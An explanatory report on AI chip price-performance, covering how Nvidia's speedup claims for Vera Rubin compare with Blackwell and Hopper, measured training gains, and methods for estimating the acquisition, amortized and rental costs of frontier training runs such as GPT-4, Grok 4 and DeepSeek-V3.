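Measured the same way, the GPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack is 3.5 times as fast as the one in the GB200 for 8-bit arithmetic and 1.6 times as fast for 16-bit, though Nvidia advertised it as five times as fast. The rack costs two to three times as much. In the first published training benchmarks, a Vera Rubin GPU was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as a GB300 GPU, which is close to the increase in price. The improvement is much clearer over longer periods. From 2023 to 2025, the average performance per dollar of newly sold AI chips grew by about 49% a year.

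### How to read a performance announcement

An advertised speedup often combines a faster chip with a change of number format. When Nvidia introduced the H100, it described the chip's matrix units as up to six times as fast as the A100's. That figure compared 8-bit numbers on the H100 with 16-bit numbers on the A100. With 16-bit numbers on both, the H100 was about three times as fast, and the change of format accounted for the remaining factor of two.

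The claim that Rubin is five times as fast as the GB200 mixes sparse and dense figures. Tom's Hardware reported in January 2026 that Rubin reaches 50 petaFLOP/s per GPU (sparse) when running models, compared with 10 (dense) for the GB200, both with 4-bit numbers. The gain is 2.5 times using sparse figures for both chips (50 and 20), and 3.5 times using dense figures (35 and 10).

Sparsity also works differently on Rubin. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that programmers mostly ignored the feature on earlier chips because forcing values to zero reduced accuracy. Rubin instead skips zeros already in the data, so the speed-up depends on how many zeros a model produces. Many engineers doubt that it will approach the advertised peak.

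Nvidia's specification pages don't follow the same convention. According to a footnote on its GB300 page, the matrix figures assume sparsity unless otherwise noted, while the training figures on its Vera Rubin page are dense. The 8-bit figures on the two pages are 720 and 1,260 petaFLOP/s per rack, which suggests a gain of 1.75 times when the true gain is 3.5 times. The 16-bit figures, 360 and 288, make the new rack look 20% slower when it is actually 60% faster.

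Larger packages and racks can also inflate a comparison. The GB200's GPU does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but it has two large compute dies to the H100's one, so each die is only about 1.26 times as fast. A whole GB200 rack is 23 times as fast as an eight-GPU H100 server, mainly because it has nine times as many GPUs. The GPU count can also change with the definition of a GPU. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia first called the Vera Rubin rack NVL144, counting each die as a GPU, and went back to NVL72 in December 2025.

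The baseline also matters, because software keeps making old chips faster. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave published results in which Vera Rubin produced ten times as much text per megawatt as the GB200. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball point out in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (2026) that the GB200 ran software from 2025. They found that Vera Rubin's advantage over a GB300 with current software was about twofold at ordinary response speeds and about fourfold at higher ones.

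The table below gives dense figures per GPU from NVIDIA's H100 datasheet, the NVIDIA page for the GB200, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* and the Vera Rubin page. The H100 datasheet's sparse figures are halved to give dense ones.

| Per GPU | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit, trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
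| 4-bit, trillion FLOP/s | – | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory speed, terabytes a second | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
| NVLink, both directions, terabytes a second | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Maximum power, watts | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,300 |

The speedup from one column to the next depends on the number format. The GB300 is 50% faster than the GB200 with 4-bit numbers but no faster with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin has 40% more processor blocks than Blackwell, runs them at a 25% higher clock speed, and doubles the width of the matrix units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Together, these changes produce the 3.5-fold gain (1.4 × 1.25 × 2). The 16-bit units did not get wider, so a lab that still trains with 16-bit numbers gets only a 1.6-fold gain.

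Specifications can also change after an announcement. Nvidia promised 13 terabytes a second of memory speed for Rubin in 2025, then 22 in January 2026. Chu and colleagues expected early chips to reach only about 20 because memory makers were struggling to meet the target. The product page now lists 19.2.

### Checking Bernstein's comparison

Bernstein compares 2,520 petaFLOP/s for a Vera Rubin rack with 720 for a Blackwell rack, a ratio of 3.5. The 2,520 is a dense 4-bit speed. If the 720 refers to a GB200, it can be read the same way, and the ratio is correct. The comparison looks suspicious because the GB200's specifications also list 720 as its sparse 8-bit speed. The dense 8-bit speeds, 1,260 and 360, give the same ratio.

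If the 720 refers to a GB300, however, the formats don't match, because 720 petaFLOP/s is that rack's sparse 8-bit speed. Its dense 4-bit speed is 1,080 petaFLOP/s, so the correct 4-bit gain would be 2.3.

Bernstein's prices for the GB200 and Vera Rubin racks are $3.4 million and $9.1 million, so the price rises by a factor of 2.7:

gain per dollar = gain in speed / increase in price = 3.5 / 2.7 = 1.3

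A dollar therefore buys about 1.3 times as much peak computation, or 1.5 times as much without the $1.28 million that Bernstein allows for storage. Counting the building, power and cooling also improves the result, to 1.6 times, because they rose in price less than the racks did. With them included, Bernstein's total per rack went from $5.9 million to about $13.2 million.

The number format makes a larger difference than any of these adjustments. The next table uses Bernstein's prices for the GB200 comparison and Morgan Stanley's prices of $4 million and $7.8 million for the GB300 comparison.

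| Dense format | Speed vs GB200 | Per dollar vs GB200 | Speed vs GB300 | Per dollar vs GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 8-bit | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 4-bit | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

At these prices, a lab training with 16-bit numbers would get less computation for its money from the new rack than from either of the old ones. With 8-bit numbers it would get 30% to 80% more. Bank of America's lower price of $6 million for Vera Rubin would raise every figure in the last column by 30%.

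### The long-run trend

Epoch AI measured price-performance across 24 kinds of chip sold between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (chips sold × peak FLOP/s × bits per number) / sum of (chips sold × price)

Multiplying by the number of bits offsets the usual gain from lower precision, so a GB200 GPU scores the same at 16 bits (2,500 × 16), 8 bits (5,000 × 8) and 4 bits (10,000 × 4). Prices are in 2025 dollars and cover only the chip or module.

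On this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, so performance per dollar doubles about every 1.7 years. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters was about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because nearly all the improvement came in the second half of the period.

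Until mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6% a year. Most spending went to the H100, which in 2023 delivered only about a quarter more performance per dollar than the A100 it replaced. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, also called the H100's gain over the A100 poor after counting ownership costs, and blamed its large price increase. Price-performance then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The data cover twelve quarters and one major change of generation, which is weak evidence for a steady rate, and the 90% interval doesn't account for how different the next change might be.

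The result also depends on how the GB300 is scored. Its 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, rather than the usual two, so multiplying speed by the number of bits doesn't fully cancel the gain from lower precision. Epoch AI's figures imply that it scored the GB300 at 4 bits. Scoring it at 8 bits and leaving the other chips unchanged would cut the average for the last quarter of 2025 by 18% and reduce growth between the first and last quarters from 40% to 31% a year.

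Comparing two chips over a longer period gives a rate similar to the fitted one. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times its performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation. That is an increase of 49% a year over nine years, or 43% a year if the GB300's performance is measured at 8-bit precision.

Published trends differ partly because they measure different things:

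| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per chip, price ignored | 36% |
| 32-bit speed per dollar, used by Cottier and colleagues | 38% |
| Computation per dollar by chip generation, since the early 2010s | 32% |
| Bit-operations per dollar, all chips sold 2023–2025 | 49% |

The 16-bit trend is from *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which Rahman published in 2024. The 32% annual growth rate is converted from the doubling time of about 2.5 years in Epoch AI's overview of AI chips.

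Cottier and colleagues used the 32-bit trend, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, to price TPUs. Such a trend uses one price and one speed for each GPU model. Our World in Data publishes a series of this kind, *GPU computational performance per dollar*, with a warning that modern training uses faster, lower-precision formats. Chip designers now put most of their effort into those formats. From the GB200 to Vera Rubin, 32-bit speed per GPU rose from 80 to 130 trillion FLOP/s, a factor of 1.6, while 8-bit speed rose by a factor of 3.5.

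The 49% trend weights chips by spending, so a better chip affects the trend only when companies buy a lot of that chip. It also includes TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, valued at what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners. A shift in spending from Nvidia's chips to TPUs would raise the average even if no chip improved. But the two trends may be consistent, since 38% lies inside the newer estimate's interval.

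### Can it continue?

Lower precision accounts for much of the growth in raw FLOP per dollar. Between the P100 and the GB300, the smallest number format that ran at higher speed went from 16 bits to 4, which allows four times as many operations for the same amount of bit-processing. Without adjusting for bits, the GB300 therefore provides about 150 times as many operations per dollar as the P100, or growth of 74% a year. Epoch AI sees little or no room for formats to shrink further. If they stay at 4 bits, raw operations per dollar can't grow faster than bit-operations per dollar.

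Labs can still gain from using number formats their chips already support. The first 4-bit entries in MLPerf Training, the industry's main training benchmark, date from November 2025. In those runs, NVIDIA switched back to 8 bits for the last few steps to protect accuracy. AMD (2026) followed with a 4-bit method in June. A lab that trains with 8-bit numbers could get one more doubling of peak speed on Vera Rubin by switching to 4 bits, if its models tolerate the change. Rubin can also store a model's parameters in about 3 bits each, but Ibarra and colleagues note that the multiplication still runs at 8 bits, so this saves memory without raising peak speed.

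Rising memory prices reduce the amount of computation a dollar buys. Morgan Stanley and Bernstein both assume that a Rubin GPU costs $55,000. At that price, it delivers 1.8 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the GB300. If Nvidia charged separately, on top of that, for the GPU's 288 gigabytes of HBM at the $53 per gigabyte that Bernstein expects for 2027, the total price would rise to about $70,000 and the gain would fall to 1.4 times.

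Chip prices also exclude the rest of the rack. At Morgan Stanley's rack prices, a dollar buys only 1.2 times as much computation as it does with the GB300, because everything around the GPU has become more expensive too. Epoch AI's trend doesn't count that equipment. If its cost keeps rising faster than the GPU's, the 49% figure will overstate how quickly the performance per dollar of complete systems improves.

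Vendors' margins explain much of the difference in computation per dollar between chips at any one time. In late 2025, a GB200 GPU delivered 1.8 times as much computation per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, Trainium2 4.4 times and Google's TPU v6e 5.9 times. Epoch AI cautions that the last two chips look better because they are valued near production cost. If the GB200's GPU, which costs about $6,400 to produce, were sold at Broadcom's estimated margin of 60%, its price would be $16,000 instead of about $37,000. By this rough adjustment, it would deliver 4.1 times as much per dollar as the H100, nearly level with Trainium2 and much closer to the TPU.

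Competition could therefore make computation cheaper without any technical progress. If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75% to 50%, its prices would halve and price-performance would double. But that could happen only once, and Nvidia expects only a small decline. AMD offers some competition on speed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*, AMD's MI325X matched Nvidia's H200 at fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained language model. SemiAnalysis estimates that the AMD chip costs $1.10 an hour to own and the H200 $1.22, so the AMD chip performed about 11% better per dollar on that test.

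Arithmetic speed is also growing faster than memory bandwidth. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, compared with 625 for the GB200 and about 910 for Vera Rubin. A program that does fewer operations per byte gains nothing from faster arithmetic units. Connections between chips have improved unevenly. NVLink is 1.7 times as fast on Vera Rubin as on the GB300, according to the product page. The bandwidth of the back-end network that joins racks doubled to 800 gigabits a second per GPU with the GB300 and doubled again with Vera Rubin.

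### Measured gains in training

Benchmarks capture these limits better than peak figures do. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality, so a number format that allows more operations per second improves the result only if the model reaches that quality sooner. But vendors submit their own carefully tuned results, and many runs last only minutes, which reveals little about breakdowns over weeks of training.

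Blackwell's first gains over Hopper, the H100's generation, came partly from software and training with 4-bit numbers. In November 2025, 2,560 Blackwell GPUs trained the benchmark version of Llama 3.1 405B in 18.79 minutes, three times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs in an earlier round of the benchmark. Speed per Blackwell GPU had risen by 42% since the previous round, when no entry used 4-bit training. Before that improvement, Blackwell was therefore only about 2.1 times as fast as Hopper, compared with 2.5 times in the 8-bit specifications.

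Patel and Nishball calculated that a GB200 had to be at least 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to justify its higher cost of ownership. Even a speedup of 2.1 times exceeds that threshold. But in August 2025 they reported that nobody had yet completed a very large training run on GB200 racks, because the NVLink connections kept failing and the software was immature. The first buyers therefore had to wait for the speedup that the benchmarks showed.

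The GB300 trains models faster than its specifications suggest. Wccftech reports that in June 2026 it was up to 60% faster than the GB200 in the same rack layout, although both have the same 8-bit speed. NVIDIA credits the GB300's larger memory and power budget. With more memory per GPU, engineers can divide a model among fewer chips, which then spend less time exchanging data. This especially helps "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and are often limited by memory.

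NVIDIA (2026) published Vera Rubin results for all seven benchmarks in November. The largest speedup was on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The benchmark took 4.14 minutes on 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs and 8.03 minutes on the same number of GB300s, a 1.9-fold speedup. On the other six benchmarks, which used between 64 and 128 GPUs, the speedup was 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold. All seven speedups are well below the 3.5-fold increase in the 8-bit specifications, and even the 2.4-fold increase in memory speed.

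Dividing these gains by the hourly cost of owning each chip shows how much training a dollar buys. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* puts that cost at $1.17 for the H100, $1.86 for the GB200 and $2.31 for the GB300. The July estimates from Ibarra and colleagues are $1.84 for the GB200, $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Vera Rubin. The comparison of the GB300 with Hopper uses a gain NVIDIA reported for Llama 3.1 405B, and both Hopper rows assume the cost of an H100.

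| Comparison | Benchmark | Speed per GPU | Cost per GPU-hour | Training per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 vs Hopper | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| GB300 vs Hopper | Llama 3.1 405B | over 4 | 2.0 | over 2.0 |
| GB300 vs GB200 | Largest reported gain | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Vera Rubin vs GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Vera Rubin vs GB300 | Six others | 1.4–1.6 | 1.5 | 0.9–1.1 |

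The move from Hopper to Blackwell roughly doubled the training a dollar buys. So far, Vera Rubin delivers at most about 30% more training per dollar than the GB300, and slightly less on some benchmarks. Morgan Stanley's rack prices nearly double from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, and at those prices even the DeepSeek-V3 gain disappears. Bank of America's prices rise by 50% and give about the same results as the table.

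Vera Rubin's results will probably improve, because they come from its first round and Nvidia had already been tuning the GB300 for a year. In three months of 2026, software improvements raised the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 by 27%, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. That is about as much as a buyer would gain per dollar by moving to Vera Rubin. Nvidia has since reported faster Vera Rubin times on three of the smaller benchmarks, but those runs are not part of the official results.

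An analyst can't assume that a new chip will reach the same utilisation as an older one. The GB300 reaches 1,648 trillion FLOP/s, or 33% of its 8-bit peak. If the GB300s in the November comparison ran at about that speed, the Vera Rubin GPUs reached roughly 3,200 trillion FLOP/s, or 18% of their 8-bit peak. Assuming 33% for both would then overstate Vera Rubin's training compute by a factor of 1.8.

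Nvidia projects a larger gain, with Vera Rubin training a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in a month on a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need. This fourfold gain exceeds even the 3.5-fold increase in peak speed, so utilisation would have to rise. The measured gains don't rule this out for so large a model, since faster memory and networks matter more when thousands of chips share the work. But multiplying the best results in the table, 1.6 for the GB300 over the GB200 and 1.9 for Vera Rubin over the GB300, gives only about 3.1, and those gains may not apply to the same model.

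Buyers may accept a small gain in training because they also use the racks to run finished models. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports up to 3.7 times the GB300's output when running models, about twice the best gain in training. If Nvidia prices a rack by its value for both uses, the price can rise faster than training performance while customers still have good reason to buy.

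## What does the hardware for one training run cost?

The hardware on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million to buy. Cottier and colleagues nevertheless put the cost of the run at $40 million. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, puts it at $78 million, according to Smart AI Trends (2026). These figures can all be right, because they measure different things:

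- Acquisition cost is the full up-front price of the hardware used for the run.
- Amortized cost is the part of that price charged to the run, according to the value the hardware loses while the run lasts.
- Rental cost is what a cloud company would charge for the same number of chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour).

### Three costs for GPT-4

SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. OpenAI has not confirmed either number, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, puts GPT-4's training compute in the least certain category. If the run took 95 days, it used 25,000 × 95 × 24 = 57 million chip-hours.

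The cluster of 25,000 A100s in the earlier example came to $768 million, or about $30,700 per GPU. This is the acquisition cost of GPT-4's training hardware, which rounds to $800 million.

The A100s were no longer new when training began, so Cottier and colleagues first work out what they were worth by then:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip / exp(t × r × ln 10)

Here t is the number of years between the hardware becoming available and the start of training, and r is the rate at which the hardware loses value, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Multiplying r by ln 10, about 2.3, converts it from orders of magnitude to the natural units the exponential function uses. The 0.14 is the same trend used to price TPUs. If a buyer can get the same performance for 28% less after a year, the old chip should be worth 28% less too.

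The A100 came out in May 2020, and the method allows 90 days for delivery. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the run began around May of that year, when the chips were about 1.75 years old. Each was then worth $30,700 / exp(1.75 × 0.322), or about $17,500. The value lost during the run is:

amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × r × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, so 57 million chip-hours is about 6,500 chip-years. Each chip-year costs 32% of $17,500, so the hardware for the run costs about $37 million.

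This formula treats the loss of value as a straight line, although the value falls along a curve, which would give $35 million. Cottier and colleagues accept the small error because they can often estimate a model's chip-hours without knowing the number of chips or days.

Electricity comes on top:

energy cost = chip-hours × peak power per chip × average share of peak × data center overhead × price per kilowatt-hour

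An eight-GPU DGX A100 draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, or 0.81 per GPU. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs average 75% of peak power during training and that a hyperscaler's cooling and power equipment adds 10%. That makes 38 million kilowatt-hours, which cost about $3 million at 8 cents each. The total is $40 million, the same as the published estimate. (The paper states its results in 2023 dollars, an adjustment left out here.)

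Rental cost is chip-hours times an hourly price. The AI Index's $78 million implies $1.37 per A100-hour. Rental estimates in the study average about twice the amortized ones, since a cloud company's price also covers buildings, staff, idle time and profit. Cottier and colleagues normally use the rate for a three-year commitment. They had asked several cloud companies for quotes and found that real prices were often well below the advertised ones.

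Acquisition cost is the right measure for determining which companies could have trained GPT-4, because a company had to raise that money or find a partner that already had the machines. Amortized cost is better for judging whether a run was worth the money to an owner who would use the same chips again. Rental cost suits a lab that rents, and it also makes runs comparable when their developers obtained hardware in different ways.

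Confusing the cost of using hardware for one training run with the cost of buying it leads to large errors in estimates of training compute. For example, dividing GPT-4's $40 million training cost by the $15,000 price of an A100 gives 2,700 chips, about a ninth of the reported number.

For an owner, the amortized figure also leaves out the cost of chips sitting idle between runs, the building, and interest on borrowed money. Its depreciation rate differs from the one in company accounts, which usually spread the chips' price evenly over a fixed and much-disputed number of years.

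### Forty-one frontier models

To find a trend, Cottier and colleagues selected 41 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. They combined these with 142 price records (52 purchase prices and 90 rental rates) for 24 kinds of chip.

The amortized hardware cost of a training run, including energy, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. This estimate depends on which models are in the sample, but barely on the method.

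| Measure | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost and energy | 41 | 2.4 | 2.0–2.9 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 22 | 3.0 | 2.4–3.7 |
| Rental cost | 36 | 2.5 | 2.1–3.1 |
| Acquisition cost | 40 | 2.5 | 2.1–3.0 |

The second row leaves out the TPU costs, which are the least certain. The first version of the study gave slightly different numbers, which are also quoted. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises that version, which covered 45 models and had a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

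The estimate that costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year dates from 2024 and uses models from 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) had found faster growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2, across 124 systems of all sizes. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave a factor of 3.5, although Epoch AI's table of training costs still lists the older figure. The newer figure fits Epoch AI's other trends better. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of a factor of 3.4 a year.

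On average, AI chips made up 44% of the combined cost of amortized hardware and energy, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17%, and energy 9%. The paper's abstract gives smaller shares for networking (9–13%) and energy (2–6%) because those are shares of the total cost of developing a model, including staff.

An individual estimate is much less reliable than the trend. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the amortized estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the number of chip-hours and the chip's price. The depreciation rate, r, contributes less because raising it has two effects that partly cancel: the chip loses value faster during the run, but it is also worth less when the run starts. Varying r between 0.10 and 0.18 changes the average cost by −15% to +10%.

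Only two models in the study had independently reported costs, and neither was near the size of GPT-4. For BLOOM, an open model trained on a French public supercomputer, Cottier and colleagues infer a true cost of about $1.2 million for the final run. They had estimated $0.8–0.9 million amortized and $2 million rented. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B lists a cluster cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The study's estimates were $0.7 million amortized and $1.5 million rented. Meta's hourly rate may have been closer to a rental price than to the hardware's loss in value, in which case the OPT-175B comparison isn't a fair test of the amortized method.

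### Adding experiments and staff

Before the final run, a lab trains smaller versions, tests ideas and abandons some attempts. For BLOOM, the smaller models took about 63% of the compute. The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. From cases like these, Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. Including this additional compute raises GPT-4's amortized hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million.

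They then estimated pay for the people who worked on four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The GPT-4 paper lists 284 contributors. They assumed that the typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the model and that a full-time researcher or engineer cost $330,000 a year, including equity. On these assumptions, staff account for 29% to 49% of development cost, hardware for 47% to 64% and energy for the rest. At those percentages, GPT-4's $90 million of hardware implies a total development cost of $140–190 million. The estimate of the time each person spent is little better than a guess. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra, which has 941 listed contributors.

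Later disclosures suggest that experiments take more than the factor of 2.2 implies. That factor would put the final run's share at 45%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and press reports on OpenAI. They found that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. But they counted all of a company's R&D compute spending in a year, including research that never led to a released model, whereas Cottier and colleagues were estimating the cost of developing one model. Experiments also use chips less efficiently, so the final run's share of the arithmetic is probably higher than its share of spending.

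### Estimates for newer models

The most expensive run in Epoch AI's cost table is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Its listed cost is $500 million, ten times the $50 million listed for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a year earlier.

Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training cost in two ways, and both gave about $490 million. The first multiplies an estimated 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. The second adds the chips' loss of value during the run to the cost of 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. Renting no longer costs twice as much as owning here, probably because H100 rental rates had fallen so far by then.

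Agreement between the two methods doesn't confirm the total, since both start from the same 246 million hours. Epoch AI derived that number from xAI's vague public statements about how much it had scaled up from Grok 3. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for the model by those hours gives 565 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 57% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, above the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical. Either xAI did much of the work with 8-bit numbers or one of the estimates is inaccurate.

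The acquisition cost is harder to estimate because it depends on how many chips xAI used. With 100,000 H100s, the run's 246 million chip-hours would take 102 days, and the hardware would cost $3.1 billion at Patel and Nishball's price of $250,000 per server, including networking and storage. With 200,000 chips, the run would take 51 days and the hardware would cost $6.3 billion. The rental cost is $490 million in both cases.

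Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million if every input were at the low end of its range and $1.2 billion if every input were at the high end, but both cases are unlikely.

Public estimates for 2026 are scarce. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the costliest run in Epoch AI's database each month and finds roughly a tenfold rise from GPT-4 to July 2026, but Grok 4 had already reached that level a year earlier. The lack of growth since then probably reflects missing estimates more than flat spending, because the database has costs for only some models.

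Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an Anthropic researcher confirmed that this includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from trial and error. A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more.

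Denain and Wu give the formula for turning such a number into dollars:

rental cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

On H100s with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million at $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning makes the cost less certain because the model spends much of that stage producing text, which keeps the arithmetic units less busy. Denain and Wu therefore assume much lower utilisation for it. If half the operations ran at 10% utilisation, the same 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost $350 million. Estimating the cost of a run therefore requires its utilisation as well as its training compute, the chip and the hourly price.

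### DeepSeek-V3 at $2 an hour

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a rental calculation of its own in December 2024, in the technical report on its model DeepSeek-V3. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, and the chip-hours divide as follows:

- 2,664,000 hours for the main training on text
- 119,000 hours to extend the length of text the model can handle
- 5,000 hours for the later stages that make it a usable assistant

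DeepSeek's training run totals 2,788,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and calculated a cost of $5.576 million. On 2,048 chips, the run would take about 57 days.

Many news reports compared this with the billions American companies were spending and concluded that DeepSeek had matched them for a tiny fraction of the money. According to the technical report, the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also leaves out staff costs, and DeepSeek didn't rent the chips. LLM Inference Anatomy's *Cost Stack* accordingly labels the cost "GPU only".

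SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That is the cost of buying their whole fleet, so it doesn't contradict the $5.6 million figure for one training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more comparable figure when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On that basis, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

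Earlier figures give estimates of the other two costs. At $35,000 per H800, including its share of the server, 2,048 chips and their network would cost about $88 million. If the chips were a year and a half old when training began, the method of Cottier and colleagues gives an amortized cost of about $3 million, including electricity. The rental figure is a little under twice that, in line with the average ratio in their study.

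### Rental rates from 2023 to late 2026

DeepSeek's $2 an hour was a normal price for a large customer at the time, but a year or two earlier many buyers would have paid far more. On-demand H100 rates, which customers pay without any commitment, peaked at $8 to $11 an hour in 2023, according to the cloud management company emma's *The NVIDIA H100 in 2026* (2026). They fell as supply caught up. Amazon cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025, and by the end of that year IntuitionLabs found rates of $3 to $4 at Amazon and Google and $1.49 to $2.99 at smaller companies.

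GPU rental prices had been falling but began to rise in the winter. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise for the H100 and attributes it to demand for Anthropic's models, wider use of open models, and newly funded labs looking for chips. Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* says the rise began in October 2025. A 40% rise to $2.35 an hour implies a starting price of about $1.70.

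Rental prices for Blackwell chips rose even faster. The investor Tunguz (2026) noted that the B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April on the price index of Ornn, a company that tracks the rental market. The B200 cost more than the older H200 when it reached the market in September 2025. A large increase in supply had cut the difference to $0.28 an hour by November, but it had widened again to $1.80 by April.

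| Period | Chip | Price per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 | $8–11 | Peak on-demand rates |
| Late 2025 | H100 | $3–4 | On demand, Amazon and Google |
| Late 2025 | H100 | $1.49–2.99 | Smaller cloud companies |
| Early 2026 | H100 | about $2.35 | Market rate after the 40% rise |
| March 2026 | B200 | $2.31 | Ornn index |
| April 2026 | B200 | $4.95 | Ornn index |
| October 2026 | H100 | $5.97 | Amazon, capacity reserved and paid in advance |
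| Autumn 2026 | H100 | $2–12, median about $3.39 | On demand, many companies |

The October price is from the updated edition of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), and the last row is from Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, on the site of a company that rents out GPUs. The rows mix different products, so the table doesn't show that any one customer's price rose from $2.35 to $5.97 during 2026. SemiAnalysis tries to avoid this problem with an index for the H100, A100 and B200. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly weighted average of quotes from large and small cloud companies and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices.

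Differences in rental prices at any one time matter as much for cost estimates as changes over time. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would cost $830 million at the autumn 2026 median of $3.39 an hour, and nearly $1.5 billion at Amazon's $5.97. An estimate of rental cost therefore needs to include the date and type of contract.

### Laws with a threshold in dollars

Legislators have faced the same choice in deciding which models a law should cover. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of "covered models" to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Until 2027, a model would have been covered if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. For a model made by further training of a covered one, the thresholds were 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $10 million.

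The bill used rental cost, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of the average market price of cloud computing when training began. The $100 million threshold was therefore the same for owners and renters. If the bill had used amortized cost, a company that owned its chips could have stayed below the threshold with a run about twice as large as a renter's. If it had used acquisition cost, the threshold would have applied to the size of the cluster, however briefly the developer used it.

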